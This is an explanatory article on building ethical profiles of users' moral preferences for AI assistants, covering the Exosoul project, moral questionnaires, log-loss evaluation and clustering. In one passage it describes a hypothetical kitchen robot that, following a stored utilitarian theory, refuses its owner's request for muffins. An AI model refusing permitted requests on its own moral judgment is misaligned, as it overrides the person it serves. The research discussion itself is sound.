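# Building models of individual users' moral preferences for AI agents: theory-based categories and data-driven personalisation

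## What an ethical profile is and how to judge one

An ethical profile is a stored description of one person's moral preferences that a software system can use to predict or guide the decisions it makes for that person. These profiles matter most for software that acts on someone's behalf, such as an assistant that books, buys and negotiates while its user does something else. Software engineers, psychologists, philosophers and machine-learning researchers all work on them, often using different terms for the same things.

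Most of the decisions at stake are small. A digital assistant booking a train ticket may have to decide whether to add an optional contribution towards decarbonisation. If it holds an early slot in the queue at a public office, it may have to decide whether to offer to swap with a man in a wheelchair who has a later one. *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world* (Donati, Gozzano and colleagues, 2026) gives both examples, along with turning down the thermostat to save energy, switching off an ad blocker for an independent newspaper, and suggesting an ethically sourced product over a cheaper one.

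The law usually leaves these matters open, and two decent people could decide them differently. To act as its user would, the assistant needs information about how much this user minds paying a little extra, how much they care about a stranger's convenience, and whether these preferences change when they are late for work. It also needs a measure of its uncertainty, so that it can stop and ask when that uncertainty is high.

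In this literature, a moral preference is what a person would choose, or judge acceptable, in a situation with moral stakes, whether or not the choice is right. Donati and colleagues state explicitly that their approach is descriptive, meaning that they want to observe how someone's moral decisions vary with circumstances without prescribing what the decisions should be.

However, this definition covers both what people choose and what they judge acceptable, and the two can differ. A user may believe that everyone ought to heat their home less and still keep the thermostat at 22 degrees. An assistant that copies the user's behaviour would leave the thermostat alone, while one that follows the user's judgment would turn it down. Either could reasonably count as respecting the user's preferences. In practice, the wording of a questionnaire tends to determine whether a profile records choices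 or judgments.

### The choices that the law leaves open

The usual way to define what a profile covers is the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics (*Soft Ethics*, 2018). Hard ethics is ordinary moral argument about rights, duties and what people ought to do, including what the law should be. Because hard ethics helps to make the law, it can also oppose the law, and someone may have a duty to break a bad rule, which Floridi calls the Rosa Parks Principle. Soft ethics covers the same subjects but asks only what people ought to do beyond existing norms, never against them. It is "post-compliance" ethics, and within it "ought" implies "may".

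Floridi was writing about the European Union's data protection law, with companies and governments in mind. He argued that soft ethics makes sense only where regulation is already morally sound, and that hard ethics is needed where a state disregards human rights.

Donati and colleagues adopted the distinction but broadened soft ethics to also include the freedom to act on one's own priorities within the law. Floridi might see a user who never pays the carbon contribution as falling short in soft ethics, whereas Donati and colleagues would see a soft-ethics preference that the profile should record. Work on profiles mostly needs this second sense, in which soft ethics covers the moral choices that law and binding norms leave to the individual.

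Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, describe hard ethics as an envelope within which a system may adapt. In their example of a drone that monitors the environment, aviation safety and airspace rules set the envelope. Within it, the drone still has to balance the quality of its data against the privacy of people on the ground and the disturbance to wildlife, and the acceptable balance may depend on the season, the location and the mood of the community. No single profile is enough to decide that balance, even a perfect model of the drone's owner, because several parties have a stake in where it flies. Autili and colleagues propose that systems negotiate between the parties, which requires a reasonably good model of each one.

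One objection is that a faithful profile serves unpleasant people as well as kind ones. Donati and colleagues accept this and compare it with the free press, whose value does not depend on what any one newspaper prints. They add that recording a preference is different from endorsing it, and that built-in hard constraints would stop a system from acting on an unlawful one. But those constraints would not block preferences that are objectionable but lawful. In their version of the queue, the man in the wheelchair is also tattooed. A user who refuses to swap because of the tattoos probably breaks no law, so the constraints would not stop the system from acting on that preference.

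### Exosoul and its two-stage plan

Much of this work comes out of Exosoul, a project funded by the University of L'Aquila in Italy. It aims to build a personal "software exoskeleton", a layer of software between a user and the digital world that blocks or adapts any interaction the user would find morally wrong. The project concentrates on exchanges of personal data, mainly with mobile apps, and on dealings with partly autonomous machines such as cars. Its designers also expect the exoskeleton to ease disputes over liability by shifting some responsibility to users, based on the ethics they have specified. With a bad profile, a user could therefore be held responsible for a decision they would never have made.

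In *Exosoul*, Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues (2022) plan to build profiles in two stages. They first identify a small set of profiles from the top down, using established psychological scales, and then plan to refine the chosen profile with data from the individual user. The resulting hybrid profile would start from a theory or a group pattern and then adjust to the person. This order is practical because the assistant needs a profile to use from the first day, when a new user has supplied almost no data. The 2022 experiment covers only the first stage.

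Earlier researchers built privacy profiles, which describe how someone likes to share data. Alfieri and colleagues want a profile with a similar purpose, but for "reflecting and predicting general moral preferences", and most of the difficulty is in making it general.

### Theory or data, group or person

Anyone who builds a profile makes two choices, which people often confuse. The first is where the categories come from. In a theory-based profile, the builder chooses the categories or dimensions in advance, from a philosophical or psychological theory of morality. In a data-driven profile, the builder estimates the groups or weights from people's answers, choices or behaviour. The second choice is whether the profile describes a group or one person. The choices are independent, so there are four combinations.

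| | The model describes a group | The model describes one person |
|---|---|---|
| **Categories from theory** | A moral type defined in advance, with the behaviour expected of that type | One user's own scores on the dimensions of the theory |
| **Categories from data** | A cluster of users whose answers resemble one another | Weights fitted to one user's own choices |

The confusion usually arises in the bottom left cell. A cluster is a group of users whom an algorithm places together because their recorded answers are similar. This is data-driven, and it can feel personal because each user's own answers determine their cluster, but everyone in the cluster gets the same prediction. Suppose a user never posts a friend's photograph without asking but happily downloads pirated films. If the algorithm places this user in a cluster that is careful about both, the model will be wrong about the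 films, and further downloads won't correct it until the system adjusts to that individual.

Exosoul's terms can be confusing because the project's top-down stage includes a grouping called data-driven. Alfieri and colleagues tried two groupings in this stage, neither of which models an individual. In the data-driven one, the pattern of 317 young people's questionnaire scores suggested the number of clusters. In the other, which they call model-driven, a psychological theory set the number at four. Even the data-driven grouping uses scales that psychologists had chosen in advance, so theory fixed the dimensions along which the data separated people into clusters.

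### What the profile has to predict

A claim that a profile "predicts moral preferences" means little unless it specifies what was predicted. The target may be a stated attitude, such as agreement that one should never harm another person, or a hypothetical choice, such as whether to stop and help a clerk whose queueing machine has broken down. It may also be reported behaviour, as in the Exosoul questionnaire, which included questions on how often people use software without a licence or read a website's privacy policy. The last possibility is actual conduct, which somebody has to observe. Each target is closer to real conduct than the one before, and success at one is weak evidence of success at the next. An assistant that pays charges and gives up slots needs to get real decisions right, but researchers mostly test it on the targets that are easier to measure.

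Some figures that sound relevant to judging a profile don't measure whether it matches the user's real preferences. In *RobEthiChor*, Filippone, Scoccia and Inverardi (2026) built robots that negotiate with one another over their users' ethical preferences. The robots reached agreement in more than 73% of scenarios, taking 0.67 seconds on average. That is a good result for a negotiation protocol, but robots with badly mistaken profiles could agree just as often.

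Once the target is clear, the test has to use data that wasn't used to build the model. Otherwise a flexible enough model can pass by memorising the answers. This is called a held-out test, and its strength depends on what the tester holds back.

Holding back some of a user's answers tests whether the profile can predict that user's answers to new questions. Holding back whole users tests whether the method works for someone new, which matters a good deal for anything estimated from many people, such as cluster boundaries. Holding back a whole area of life, such as privacy, energy use or help for strangers, tests whether the profile captures anything that applies across domains. Random splitting, the most common procedure, is the easiest test because the same people and questions usually appear in both the training and test data.

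### Baselines, accuracy and log loss

High accuracy on held-out questions still proves little if most people answer those questions the same way. Suppose 90% of people would swap slots with the man in the wheelchair. A program that answers "yes" for everyone would then be right 90% of the time without using any information about individuals. The useful measure is therefore a profile's gain over a no-person baseline, which predicts answers from the question alone. A profile that scores 91% when the baseline scores 90% has added one percentage point.

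Accuracy, the share of predictions that come out right, is the natural measure, and it is a blunt one. It counts a confident prediction and a hesitant one alike, as long as both fall on the correct side of 50%. An assistant that must decide when to act and when to ask needs good probabilities, and log loss scores those directly. For $N$ yes-or-no answers, where $y_i$ is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of a yes,

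$$\text{log loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,\right].$$

For a single answer, this is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual answer. Lower scores are better. A probability of 100% scores 0, and a probability of 50% scores 0.69.

Suppose the baseline, which uses only data on how people in general respond, gives a 60% probability that a user will say yes to a question about the carbon contribution. The profile, which uses some information about this user, gives 75%. If the user says yes, the loss is −ln 0.60, or 0.51, for the baseline and −ln 0.75, or 0.29, for the profile. Both forecasts have the same accuracy on this question, because both gave the correct answer a probability above 50%.

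Now suppose the user had said no. The baseline's loss would be 0.92 and the profile's 1.39, because the profile was more confident in the wrong answer. Across many such questions, a profile that always gives 75% beats a baseline that always gives 60% only if the user says yes more than about 68% of the time. Log loss is useful because, over the long run, a model gets its best score by giving the probabilities its evidence supports. No profile will get the loss to zero, partly because people do not always answer the same question the same way twice.

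### Why "general" needs a test across domains

A profile built from answers about privacy and copyright might predict new answers about privacy very well for at least two reasons. It may capture something broad, perhaps the user's regard for other people's interests, or it may capture a habit that applies only to online life. More privacy questions cannot distinguish these explanations, because the profile would be expected to do well under both. The tester has to apply the same profile, without refitting it, to the queue and thermostat cases and check whether it still beats the no-person baseline.

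Existing schemes tend to assume the broad explanation. Donati and colleagues assume that people act consistently in similar situations, so that a helpful person helps whenever somebody needs it, though they acknowledge that this may not hold. When a helpful person acts selfishly, they presume that some interfering factor kept the disposition from showing, much as a stressful job may make a kind person curt. This is sensible but hard to refute, since one can always find an interfering factor afterwards. A forecast for a new domain, with the interfering factors named beforehand, would test the assumption.

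*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, shows what such a forecast could look like. It sorts scenarios by which of four considerations they involve: consequences for others, consequences for oneself, personal experience and respect for the law. A preference drawn from one scenario then applies to every scenario that involves the same considerations. One scenario, ripe fruit in an unattended private park, involves respect for the law. If unlicensed software also involves respect for the law and nothing else, then under this scheme someone who leaves the fruit alone should leave the software alone too, though plenty of people might not. The paper is a formal proposal and doesn't test this, but the scheme is specific enough for someone to do so.

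### How little personal traits added in a large experiment

Few studies of moral judgment report held-out scores that cleanly separate the person's contribution from the situation's. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026) provides one useful set, although its main subject is social influence and its test of personal traits is a by-product.

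Chen and colleagues took 135 everyday disputes from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Each of 2,159 adults read two of the disputes, gave a verdict on each, and rated their confidence on a four-point scale. Some then saw how the forum's users had divided, some saw how certain each side had sounded, and some saw both. A control group saw neither and instead labelled the dispute with a topic. Everyone then judged the same dispute again. The researchers counted a judgment as weakened if the verdict flipped or the confidence fell.

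In the control group, 5.3% of judgments weakened, compared with 15.9% among people who saw how opinion had divided but were given no arguments. Within the second group, the figure was 27.3% for people in the minority and 7.9% for people in the majority. This alone complicates profiling, because an answer collected just after someone has read the comments may partly reflect what they read.

Chen and colleagues then asked which facts best predicted whether a judgment would weaken. They scored the models by average log-likelihood on held-out answers, which is log loss with the sign reversed. They preferred this to accuracy for the reasons given above. In their data, only about 11% of judgments weakened, so a useless model that always predicts "no weakening" would still be right about 89% of the time.

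The starting model used each person's initial confidence and the social information they had seen. Adding every personal trait that helped (decision-making style, intellectual humility, sex and nationality) lowered its log loss from 0.3152 to 0.3062. This means the typical probability the model assigned to what actually happened rose from about 73.0% to 73.6%. Most of the gain came from decision-making style. The Big Five personality traits, the set psychologists use most, improved the log loss by only 0.0001 on their own. The percentages shown on the screen had improved it by 0.0227, two and a half times as much as all the useful traits together. The results were similar for predicting which judgments would grow stronger, where traits lowered the loss from 0.4619 to 0.4567.

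The test was also easy because Chen and colleagues split the data by answer, not by person. Most people in a test portion therefore had their other answer in the training portion. Each dispute had about 32 answers, so the same disputes appeared in both portions too. The researchers also used the held-out scores to choose which traits to keep, which slightly inflates the final figure.

The traits were mostly measures of personality and thinking style and included no scale of moral values, so the result shouldn't be read as the failure of an ethical profile. The outcome was also whether a judgment changed, and a trait that predicts this poorly might better predict the verdict itself. The comparison with the on-screen percentages is somewhat lopsided, because the experiment was designed to make those percentages matter. Still, the numbers give a rough sense of how well a general personality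 questionnaire might predict a particular moral response.

The experiment also could not show how well a model of each individual might have performed. When Chen and colleagues gave every participant a separate term, the crudest form of personalisation, the log loss for weakening rose by 0.462. Each person had given only two answers, so the model had almost no data for estimating those terms.

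## Sorting users by moral theory

Psychologists have written questionnaires about morality as well as personality tests like those in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Anyone who needs an ethical profile quickly will probably start with a morality questionnaire. It scores each user on the dimensions along which people differ according to a moral theory. The builder can then use the scores to sort users into a few types and set default behaviour for each type.

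### Ethics Position Theory

Alfieri and colleagues chose Ethics Position Theory for Exosoul's first profiles. The psychologist Donelson Forsyth developed the theory into a questionnaire in 1980. It traces part of people's moral disagreement to differences in their idealism and relativism. Idealism here means the conviction that people should avoid harming others, and someone low in it thinks harm is sometimes unavoidable. Relativism is doubt that any moral rule holds for everyone everywhere.

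The original questionnaire has ten statements on idealism and ten on relativism. EMERGE's *Ethics Position Questionnaire (EPQ)* gives one idealism statement as "One should never psychologically or physically harm another person". A typical relativism statement is that "what is ethical varies from one situation and society to another".

Checking that such statements measure exactly two things is harder than writing them. O'Boyle and Forsyth (2021), in *Individual differences in ethics positions*, examined the answers of 2,778 people. If the theory is right, the idealism answers should rise and fall together, as should the relativism answers, and the two sets should be largely unrelated. The original 20 statements fitted this pattern poorly, scoring 0.78 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0.95 is the usual minimum for a good fit. Some statements were wordy, and one used the word "risk", which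 people understand in different ways. Two statements about lying seemed to form a third scale.

O'Boyle and Forsyth cut the questionnaire to five statements per scale, called it the EPQ-5, and raised the index to 0.95. The index reached 0.98 among more than 10,000 volunteers on a research website. The two scores were almost uncorrelated, so a person's idealism is practically no guide to their relativism. The EPQ-5 omits the statements about lying, which makes the questionnaire cleaner, but a user's views on white lies could be useful to an assistant that negotiates for them.

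Splitting each scale into low and high gives four types.

| | Low relativism | High relativism |
|---|---|---|
| **Low idealism** | Exceptionist: accepts moral rules but allows exceptions when the benefits offset the harm | Subjectivist: relies neither on universal rules nor on a duty to avoid harm |
| **High idealism** | Absolutist: holds to universal rules and wants to avoid harming anyone | Situationist: wants to avoid harm but judges each case without a fixed rule |

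Absolutists come closest to deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever their results. *The effects of idealism and relativism on the moral judgement* reports that absolutists consistently judge immoral acts most harshly in experiments.

### Scoring one user

Suppose a user rates the ten statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The five idealism answers are 4, 4, 4, 3 and 4, and the five relativism answers are 2, 3, 4, 2 and 3. Each score is an average:

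$$\text{idealism} = \frac{4+4+4+3+4}{5} = 3.8 \qquad \text{relativism} = \frac{2+3+4+2+3}{5} = 2.8$$

Turning these numbers into a type requires a cutoff between high and low. The theory doesn't include one, so O'Boyle and Forsyth used the medians of their larger sample, which were 3.6 for idealism and 3.1 for relativism. By that standard, the user is high in idealism and low in relativism, and therefore an absolutist.

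In their smaller sample, the medians were 4.0 for idealism and 3.0 for relativism, which would make the same user an exceptionist. The type therefore depends on the comparison group as well as on the person, and a builder who takes cut-offs from a website's volunteers will classify everyone else relative to those volunteers. Changing one answer can also change the type. Under the larger sample's medians, raising a single relativism answer from 2 to 4 brings the user's relativism score to 3.2 and turns an absolutist into a situationist, yet users with idealism scores of 3.8 and 5.0 get the same label.

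O'Boyle and Forsyth acknowledge that statisticians call this kind of splitting "a bad idea". They defend it partly because philosophers have always described distinct positions, and partly because a clustering algorithm found four groups in their data that matched the four types for 89% of 8,692 people. This match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because both methods used the same two scores. When two scores are uncorrelated, an algorithm that groups neighbouring points will probably divide them into rough quarters even if people vary continuously between the types. (Exosoul's own clustering, which was based partly on this theory, used a wider set of scales.) An assistant doesn't need the split anyway, since it can store scores such as 3.8 and 2.8 as easily as the word "absolutist".

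Whichever the agent stores, it needs a rule linking scores to decisions before it can act. Neither score shows whether this user would pay a little extra for decarbonisation or give up a place in a queue. The idealism statements are about causing harm, but giving up the place prevents a small inconvenience. Somebody has to write the rule or estimate it from data, and the questionnaire provides neither the rule nor the data.

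### Foundations, cooperation, values and precepts

Moral Foundations Theory holds that moral judgment rests on several separate concerns, originally care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Its questionnaire, the MFQ, asks how relevant various considerations are to right and wrong, and how far people agree with particular moral statements. The score for each foundation is the sum of six answers and ranges from 0 to 30. *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008) lists the average scores of politically moderate Americans as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Liberals tend to score a bit higher on care and fairness and much lower on the other three, and conservatives show roughly the opposite pattern.

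The 2023 revision, MFQ-2, splits fairness into equality, which concerns equal outcomes, and proportionality, which concerns rewards that match merit. The distinction could matter to an assistant dividing a bill or a prize. The study behind MFQ-2 covered 25 populations, but PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* notes that it included only people educated enough to complete an online survey. Researchers have also used the scores to describe a person to a language model.

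According to morality as cooperation, a theory from Curry and colleagues, morality is a collection of responses to recurring problems of cooperation, such as what people owe their family or how they divide property. Its questionnaire resembles the MFQ but has a section for each kind of problem.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values covers more than morality. It includes benevolence and conformity alongside hedonism, achievement and power. The original list has ten values, and a later one has 19. Schwartz arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones opposite. In his survey, people rate each value from −1 (opposed to it) to 7 (supremely important). A scale that covers both moral and other values has some appeal for an AI assistant, because many of its decisions weigh a moral consideration against comfort or money.

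The Preference for Precepts Implied in Moral Theories scale is the closest to textbook philosophy. *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025) used an 11-item version. People rate from 1 to 7 how much it matters to them, when they think about right and wrong, whether those involved have good motives, respect their duties, or cause happiness or suffering. Four items represent virtue ethics, four represent deontology and three represent utilitarianism.

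### Why builders like these scales

These questionnaires are attractive mainly because they require little from users. A new user can respond to the EPQ-5's ten statements in a couple of minutes, and even the MFQ has only 32 questions, two of which are attention checks. The assistant also needs no record of the user's past behaviour, so it doesn't have to monitor anyone.

Users can also understand the result. Someone who sees "you put avoiding harm first and are wary of universal rules" can disagree and correct it, which is much harder to do with several hundred fitted weights.

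In *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, Rautenbach and Keet (2020) also argue that modelling a person's ethical theory saves storage. They think recording all of a person's specific moral opinions could take gigabytes. A structured description of the person's theory fits in a few kilobytes, and a program can reason from it. They wrote such descriptions for utilitarianism, egoism, Kantianism and divine command theory.

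In one of Rautenbach and Keet's examples, a kitchen robot's obese owner wants another batch of chocolate muffins. Under egoism the robot bakes them, because the owner would enjoy them. Under utilitarianism it refuses, because of the cost to public health care. The example also shows that such a file leaves out a lot, since few people hold any theory so strictly that they would want it to decide a case like this. Rautenbach and Keet tested whether a computer can represent the theories, which doesn't establish whether a stored theory predicts what the user would choose.

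### From questionnaire scores to judgments and conduct

Moral scales predict other moral scales fairly well. Among 8,635 people, O'Boyle and Forsyth found a correlation of 0.53 between idealism and the MFQ's care score, so each accounts for about 28% of the variation in the other. Relativism correlated at −0.33 with purity. Among 3,765 people, idealism correlated at 0.42 with Schwartz's values of concern for others. But a person who agrees that one should never harm anybody will naturally also agree that compassion is a crucial virtue, and both answers are equally removed from an actual decision.

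There is less evidence that these questionnaires predict moral judgments and behaviour. O'Boyle and Forsyth say the older questionnaire has helped to predict moral judgments, and cite two meta-analyses, one on unethical decisions at work and one on ethical judgments. They describe the evidence that it predicts intentions and actual behaviour as "mixed", and they make no predictive claim for the EPQ-5.

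Pflanzer and colleagues tested whether a person's moral theory changes how they judge a concrete case. They surveyed people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. The method should work best on this group because they are likely to have a moral theory and to know what it is. An algorithm used answers to the 11-item scale to sort 274 of them into 159 virtue ethicists, 78 utilitarians and 37 deontologists. Each person then rated the acceptability of two everyday driving stories on a ten-point scale. In one, a parent rushing a child to school meets a yellow light. The researchers varied whether the driver had a good or bad character, whether they obeyed the traffic rules, and whether the outcome was good.

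Obeying the rules raised the rating by 2.73 points, good character by about 2.1 and a good outcome by 1.08. Pflanzer and colleagues found no significant difference in how the groups weighted these factors. If the labels meant what they appear to mean, the virtue ethicists should have given more weight to character, the deontologists to the rules and the utilitarians to the outcome.

The researchers suggest that people may share a core of moral intuitions about traffic. Alternatively, the scale may sort people badly. The "virtue ethicists" rated consequences at 5.93 on average, above the utilitarians' 5.53, and rated duties at 5.47, above the deontologists' 5.15. The largest group seems to consist of people who thought everything was important. The test was also weak, because each story had eight versions and only about five of the 37 deontologists saw any one of them. It could easily have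 missed a modest difference between groups. The researchers fitted separate weights for each person, but two ratings can't determine three weights. The study therefore gives the labels no support, but it doesn't show that they are useless.

### Reading a theory off people's choices

Instead of using a questionnaire, a builder can measure how far someone's choices agree with each theory. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023) did this in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, using data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. They scored each of the 51,122 people who had answered all 13 dilemmas on six principles. Each score is the percentage of the person's choices that clearly fit the principle.

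| Principle | The choice that fits it |
|---|---|
| Sentient utilitarianism | Save the most lives, animals included |
| Classical utilitarianism | Save the most human lives |
| Hedonistic utilitarianism | Save the most years of human life |
| Agent-centred deontology | Sacrifice the passengers to spare pedestrians |
| Patient-centred deontology | The same, and where that is impossible, do not swerve |
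| Contractarian deontology | Save pedestrians who are crossing legally |

Suppose the car can either hit two elderly people who are crossing legally or crash into a barrier and kill its one passenger, a child. Kuilman and colleagues assumed that a child is 10, an older person is 60, and everyone lives to 85, so saving the child preserves 75 years of life and saving the pedestrians preserves 50. Choosing to save the pedestrians goes against hedonistic utilitarianism but agrees with the other five principles, so it raises the respondent's score on all five. The respondent may have had only one of those principles in mind, or a reason that isn't on the list, such as respect for the old.

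With 13 choices per person, scores like these will often fail to separate one principle from another. The scores also depend on how the researcher translates each theory into a rule, which Kuilman and colleagues stress has a large effect on their results. They left out virtue ethics because it is hard to formalise. They also ignored the characters' gender, fitness and social status, reasoning that these are irrelevant under the theories. That is reasonable for measuring agreement with the theories, but a profile has to predict the user's choices, which these traits may affect.

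Kuilman and colleagues used the scores to fill a hypothetical parliament of moral theories and compare voting rules, so their large sample provides little evidence about how well the scores predict a person's choices. They don't report a direct test of this, such as scoring people on 12 of their choices and predicting the thirteenth.

### Principles chosen for their predictive value

The most informative numbers come from a study that kept principles based on how well they predicted people's moral judgments. Over and Greenberg describe it in *Research Report*. The study was run by Clearer Thinking, a group that makes free online tools for self-knowledge. The researchers began with 38 principles that might explain why someone finds an act wrong, and wrote 323 short scenarios. Two language models rated how strongly each scenario violated each principle, and a person settled their disagreements.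 Then 359 people in the United States each rated the immorality of about 130 scenarios from 0 to 5.

For each participant, the researchers fitted a separate linear model, which can be written as

$$\text{predicted rating} = a + w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_{38} x_{38}$$

where each $x$ is the degree to which the scenario violates a principle, each $w$ is the weight this person gives to that principle, and $a$ is a constant. They allowed no negative weights, because they doubted that anyone thinks an act better for being dishonest. They then dropped principles that were vague, rarely useful or no help to prediction, which left 15. Kant's rule against treating people merely as means went because it improved accuracy not at all. Physical pain went because, with the other principles in the model, it helped with very few people.

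The model accounted for 47% of the variation in the median participant's ratings (R² = 0.47), measured on ratings held back from the fitting. The mean R² was 0.38. For more than half of the participants, the model needed eight or fewer principles, and these differed from person to person.

These figures are encouraging, but they are not compared with a baseline that ignores who is giving the rating. Such a baseline would probably do fairly well, since Americans on average see almost nothing wrong with a grandparent who praises a gap-toothed smile, and rate drugging an acquaintance's drink close to 5. How much the personal weights add to it is unknown, but there is room for improvement. Over's *Understanding Moral Disagreement Through Data* reports that ratings of a single scenario had an average standard deviation of about 1.2, compared with about 1.46 if people had spread their answers evenly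 over the whole scale.

The same study also refitted everyone's model with seven foundations from Moral Foundations Theory in place of the 15 principles. People who put more weight on care, equality and liberty tended to be progressive, and those who put more weight on the other four foundations tended to be conservative. Over and Greenberg report no R² for this version, so the comparison doesn't show which set of categories predicts better. Moral foundations are meant to apply across cultures, whereas the 15 principles include one called Christianity, which is useful for predictions about Americans but would need replacing elsewhere.

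The model learned each person's weights from their ratings of about 100 scenarios and then predicted their ratings of more scenarios of the same kind, so the result doesn't show that moral questionnaires work. Asking a user whether they agree with ten general statements provides much less information. Even Clearer Thinking's public tool asks for at least 45 ratings.

The links to behaviour were weak. In a hypothetical game, the share of $100 that people said they would give a stranger correlated at 0.16 with their weight on inequality, which explains less than 3% of the variation. Surprisingly, reported donations to charity correlated at 0.19 with the weight on impurity. The researchers tested many pairs and warn that some of the correlations are probably flukes.

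### The case against labels, and what defenders can say

Exosoul's researchers abandoned this approach within about a year. In *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World*, Alfieri, Donati and colleagues (2023) blame the first questionnaire's "poor predictive powers", though they give no figure for them. They conclude that calling someone idealistic or Machiavellian is neither necessary nor sufficient to determine how that person will act. The questionnaire also mixed idealism and relativism with personality traits such as narcissism and conscientiousness, so its failure can't be attributed to Ethics Position Theory alone.

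They also dislike the labels, which they find judgmental. A defender can accept this objection and lose little by dropping the labels and keeping the scores.

Donati and colleagues raise a related objection, that Schwartz's terms aren't purely descriptive. "Benevolence" already implies approval, so a high rating may show only that the user knows which answer sounds good. Forsyth's *Making Moral Judgments* (2020) describes a 1968 study in which 100 people rated 555 words used to describe people. Moral words such as "honest" and "liar" received ratings at the extremes, and people agreed about them more than about other words. That agreement is the main problem for a profile, because a question that everyone answers alike can't be used to distinguish between users.

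The objection applies less to some scales than others. People disagree a good deal about relativism, where the average score is close to the middle of the scale. Schwartz's survey lets people say they oppose a value. A scorer can also subtract each person's average rating from all their ratings, so only their priorities remain. That might have helped with the philosophers who rated everything as important.

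The worry about generality is harder to answer. Alfieri and colleagues argue in the 2023 paper that scores for separate domains, such as family, group or property, may apply only within those domains. *Morality on the road* offers some support for this. People gave sharply different weight to the driver's character in the school run story and in a second story about taking a cat to the vet, although both were about driving. However, the cat story worked poorly in general, so it may have been a bad test.

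Defenders can reply that idealism and relativism aren't tied to any domain, and that the questionnaire Exosoul adopted instead has only 13 scenarios and is open to the same doubt. The doubt also applies to principles derived from data. When the blogger Stephen Downes tried the Clearer Thinking tool, he found its questions were almost all about gender relations and diversity, and thought ethics surely covered more. None of these studies included the cross-domain test that would settle the question.

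Defenders have one more argument, which is that a general score should predict a pattern of behaviour better than it predicts any single act. If a score correlates at $r$ with each act, and the acts correlate at $\rho$ with one another, its correlation with the average of $k$ acts is

$$r_k = \frac{r\sqrt{k}}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

With $r = 0.2$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the correlation with the average of 20 acts is about 0.53. So a scale that barely predicts individual decisions could still predict fairly well how considerate someone is over a month. This is a fair defence of the scales as psychological measures, but it is less help to an assistant deciding whether to turn down the heating tonight, because the correlation for that one decision is still 0.2, which accounts for 4% of the variation.

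## Grouping users from their questionnaire answers

One scale may predict a single decision badly, but several together might do better if people with similar patterns of scores also behave alike. In Exosoul's first experiment, Alfieri and colleagues tested this by measuring students on seven scales, grouping them with an algorithm, and checking whether the groups reported different online habits. *Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society* (2022), from the same project, groups users by their privacy preferences.

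### K-means and Ward's method

Someone with seven scale scores is a point in a seven-dimensional space, and people with similar scores lie close together. K-means is a popular algorithm for dividing such points into groups. The researcher chooses the number of groups, K. In the version that Chen and Witten (2022), in *Selective inference for k-means clustering*, describe, the algorithm picks K people at random as the first centres and assigns everyone to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its group, reassigns everyone, and repeats these two steps until nobody changes group. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

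$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{i \in C_k} \lVert x_i - m_k \rVert^2$$

Here $x_i$ is person $i$'s set of scores, $C_k$ is group $k$, and $m_k$ is the average of that group. The algorithm can stop before it reaches the smallest total, so a different random start may produce different groups. It also returns K groups even if the data contain no distinct groups. Scales with a wide spread would otherwise dominate the distances, so researchers usually first convert every score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below the sample average.

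Ward's method doesn't need K in advance. It starts with every person as a separate group and keeps merging the two groups whose merger adds least to the same total. Merging groups A and B, with $n_A$ and $n_B$ members, adds

$$\frac{n_A n_B}{n_A + n_B}\,\lVert m_A - m_B \rVert^2$$

The mergers form a tree. The researcher stops just before the merger that would sharply increase the differences within groups, and the number of groups at that point is K. This involves some judgment. A common procedure uses Ward's method to choose K and then k-means to assign users to groups.

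### The silhouette score

The silhouette score measures how well separated the resulting groups are. For each person, let $a$ be the average distance to the other members of their own group, and $b$ the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. Then

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for the whole solution is the average of $s$ over everyone. A value near 1 means tight groups that lie far apart, and a value near 0 means that people sit on the border between groups. If a user is 2.8 units from their own group on average and 4.0 from the next one, their silhouette is 1.2/4.0, or 0.3.

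By a common rule of thumb, an average silhouette score above 0.7 is strong, above 0.5 reasonable and above 0.25 weak. Dalmaijer, Nord and Astle (2022), in *Statistical power for cluster analysis*, use 0.5 as the threshold for saying that a dataset contains clusters. Their simulations show that real groups can fall below this threshold if they partly overlap. The distance between groups mattered most, and adding more people beyond 20 or 30 per group didn't help much. They advise researchers to use clustering only when they expect a large separation.

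The highest silhouette score that any grouping could reach also differs between datasets, and *An upper bound of the silhouette validation metric for clustering* (2025) gives a way to calculate an upper limit for it. A score of 0.3 might therefore be close to the maximum for some data. This only partly justifies a low score, though, because a low upper limit can itself be a sign that the data contain no groups.

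### What the Exosoul experiment measured

Alfieri and colleagues recruited 330 people aged 18 to 35 at the University of L'Aquila, with an average age of 20.5. The online questionnaire took about 15 minutes. After the researchers removed 13 people with extreme scores, 317 remained.

Two of the seven scales, idealism and relativism, came from the EPQ-5, and the researchers added a digital example beside each statement. Two more measured conscientiousness and honesty-humility, a tendency to be fair and modest even when one could get away with exploiting others. Another two measured narcissism and Machiavellianism (for example, "I tend to manipulate others to get my way"). The last measured normativism, the view that value comes from external norms, with only three statements. Reliability, which is close to 1 when people answer the statements in a scale consistently, ranged from 0.63 for idealism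 to 0.81 for narcissism.

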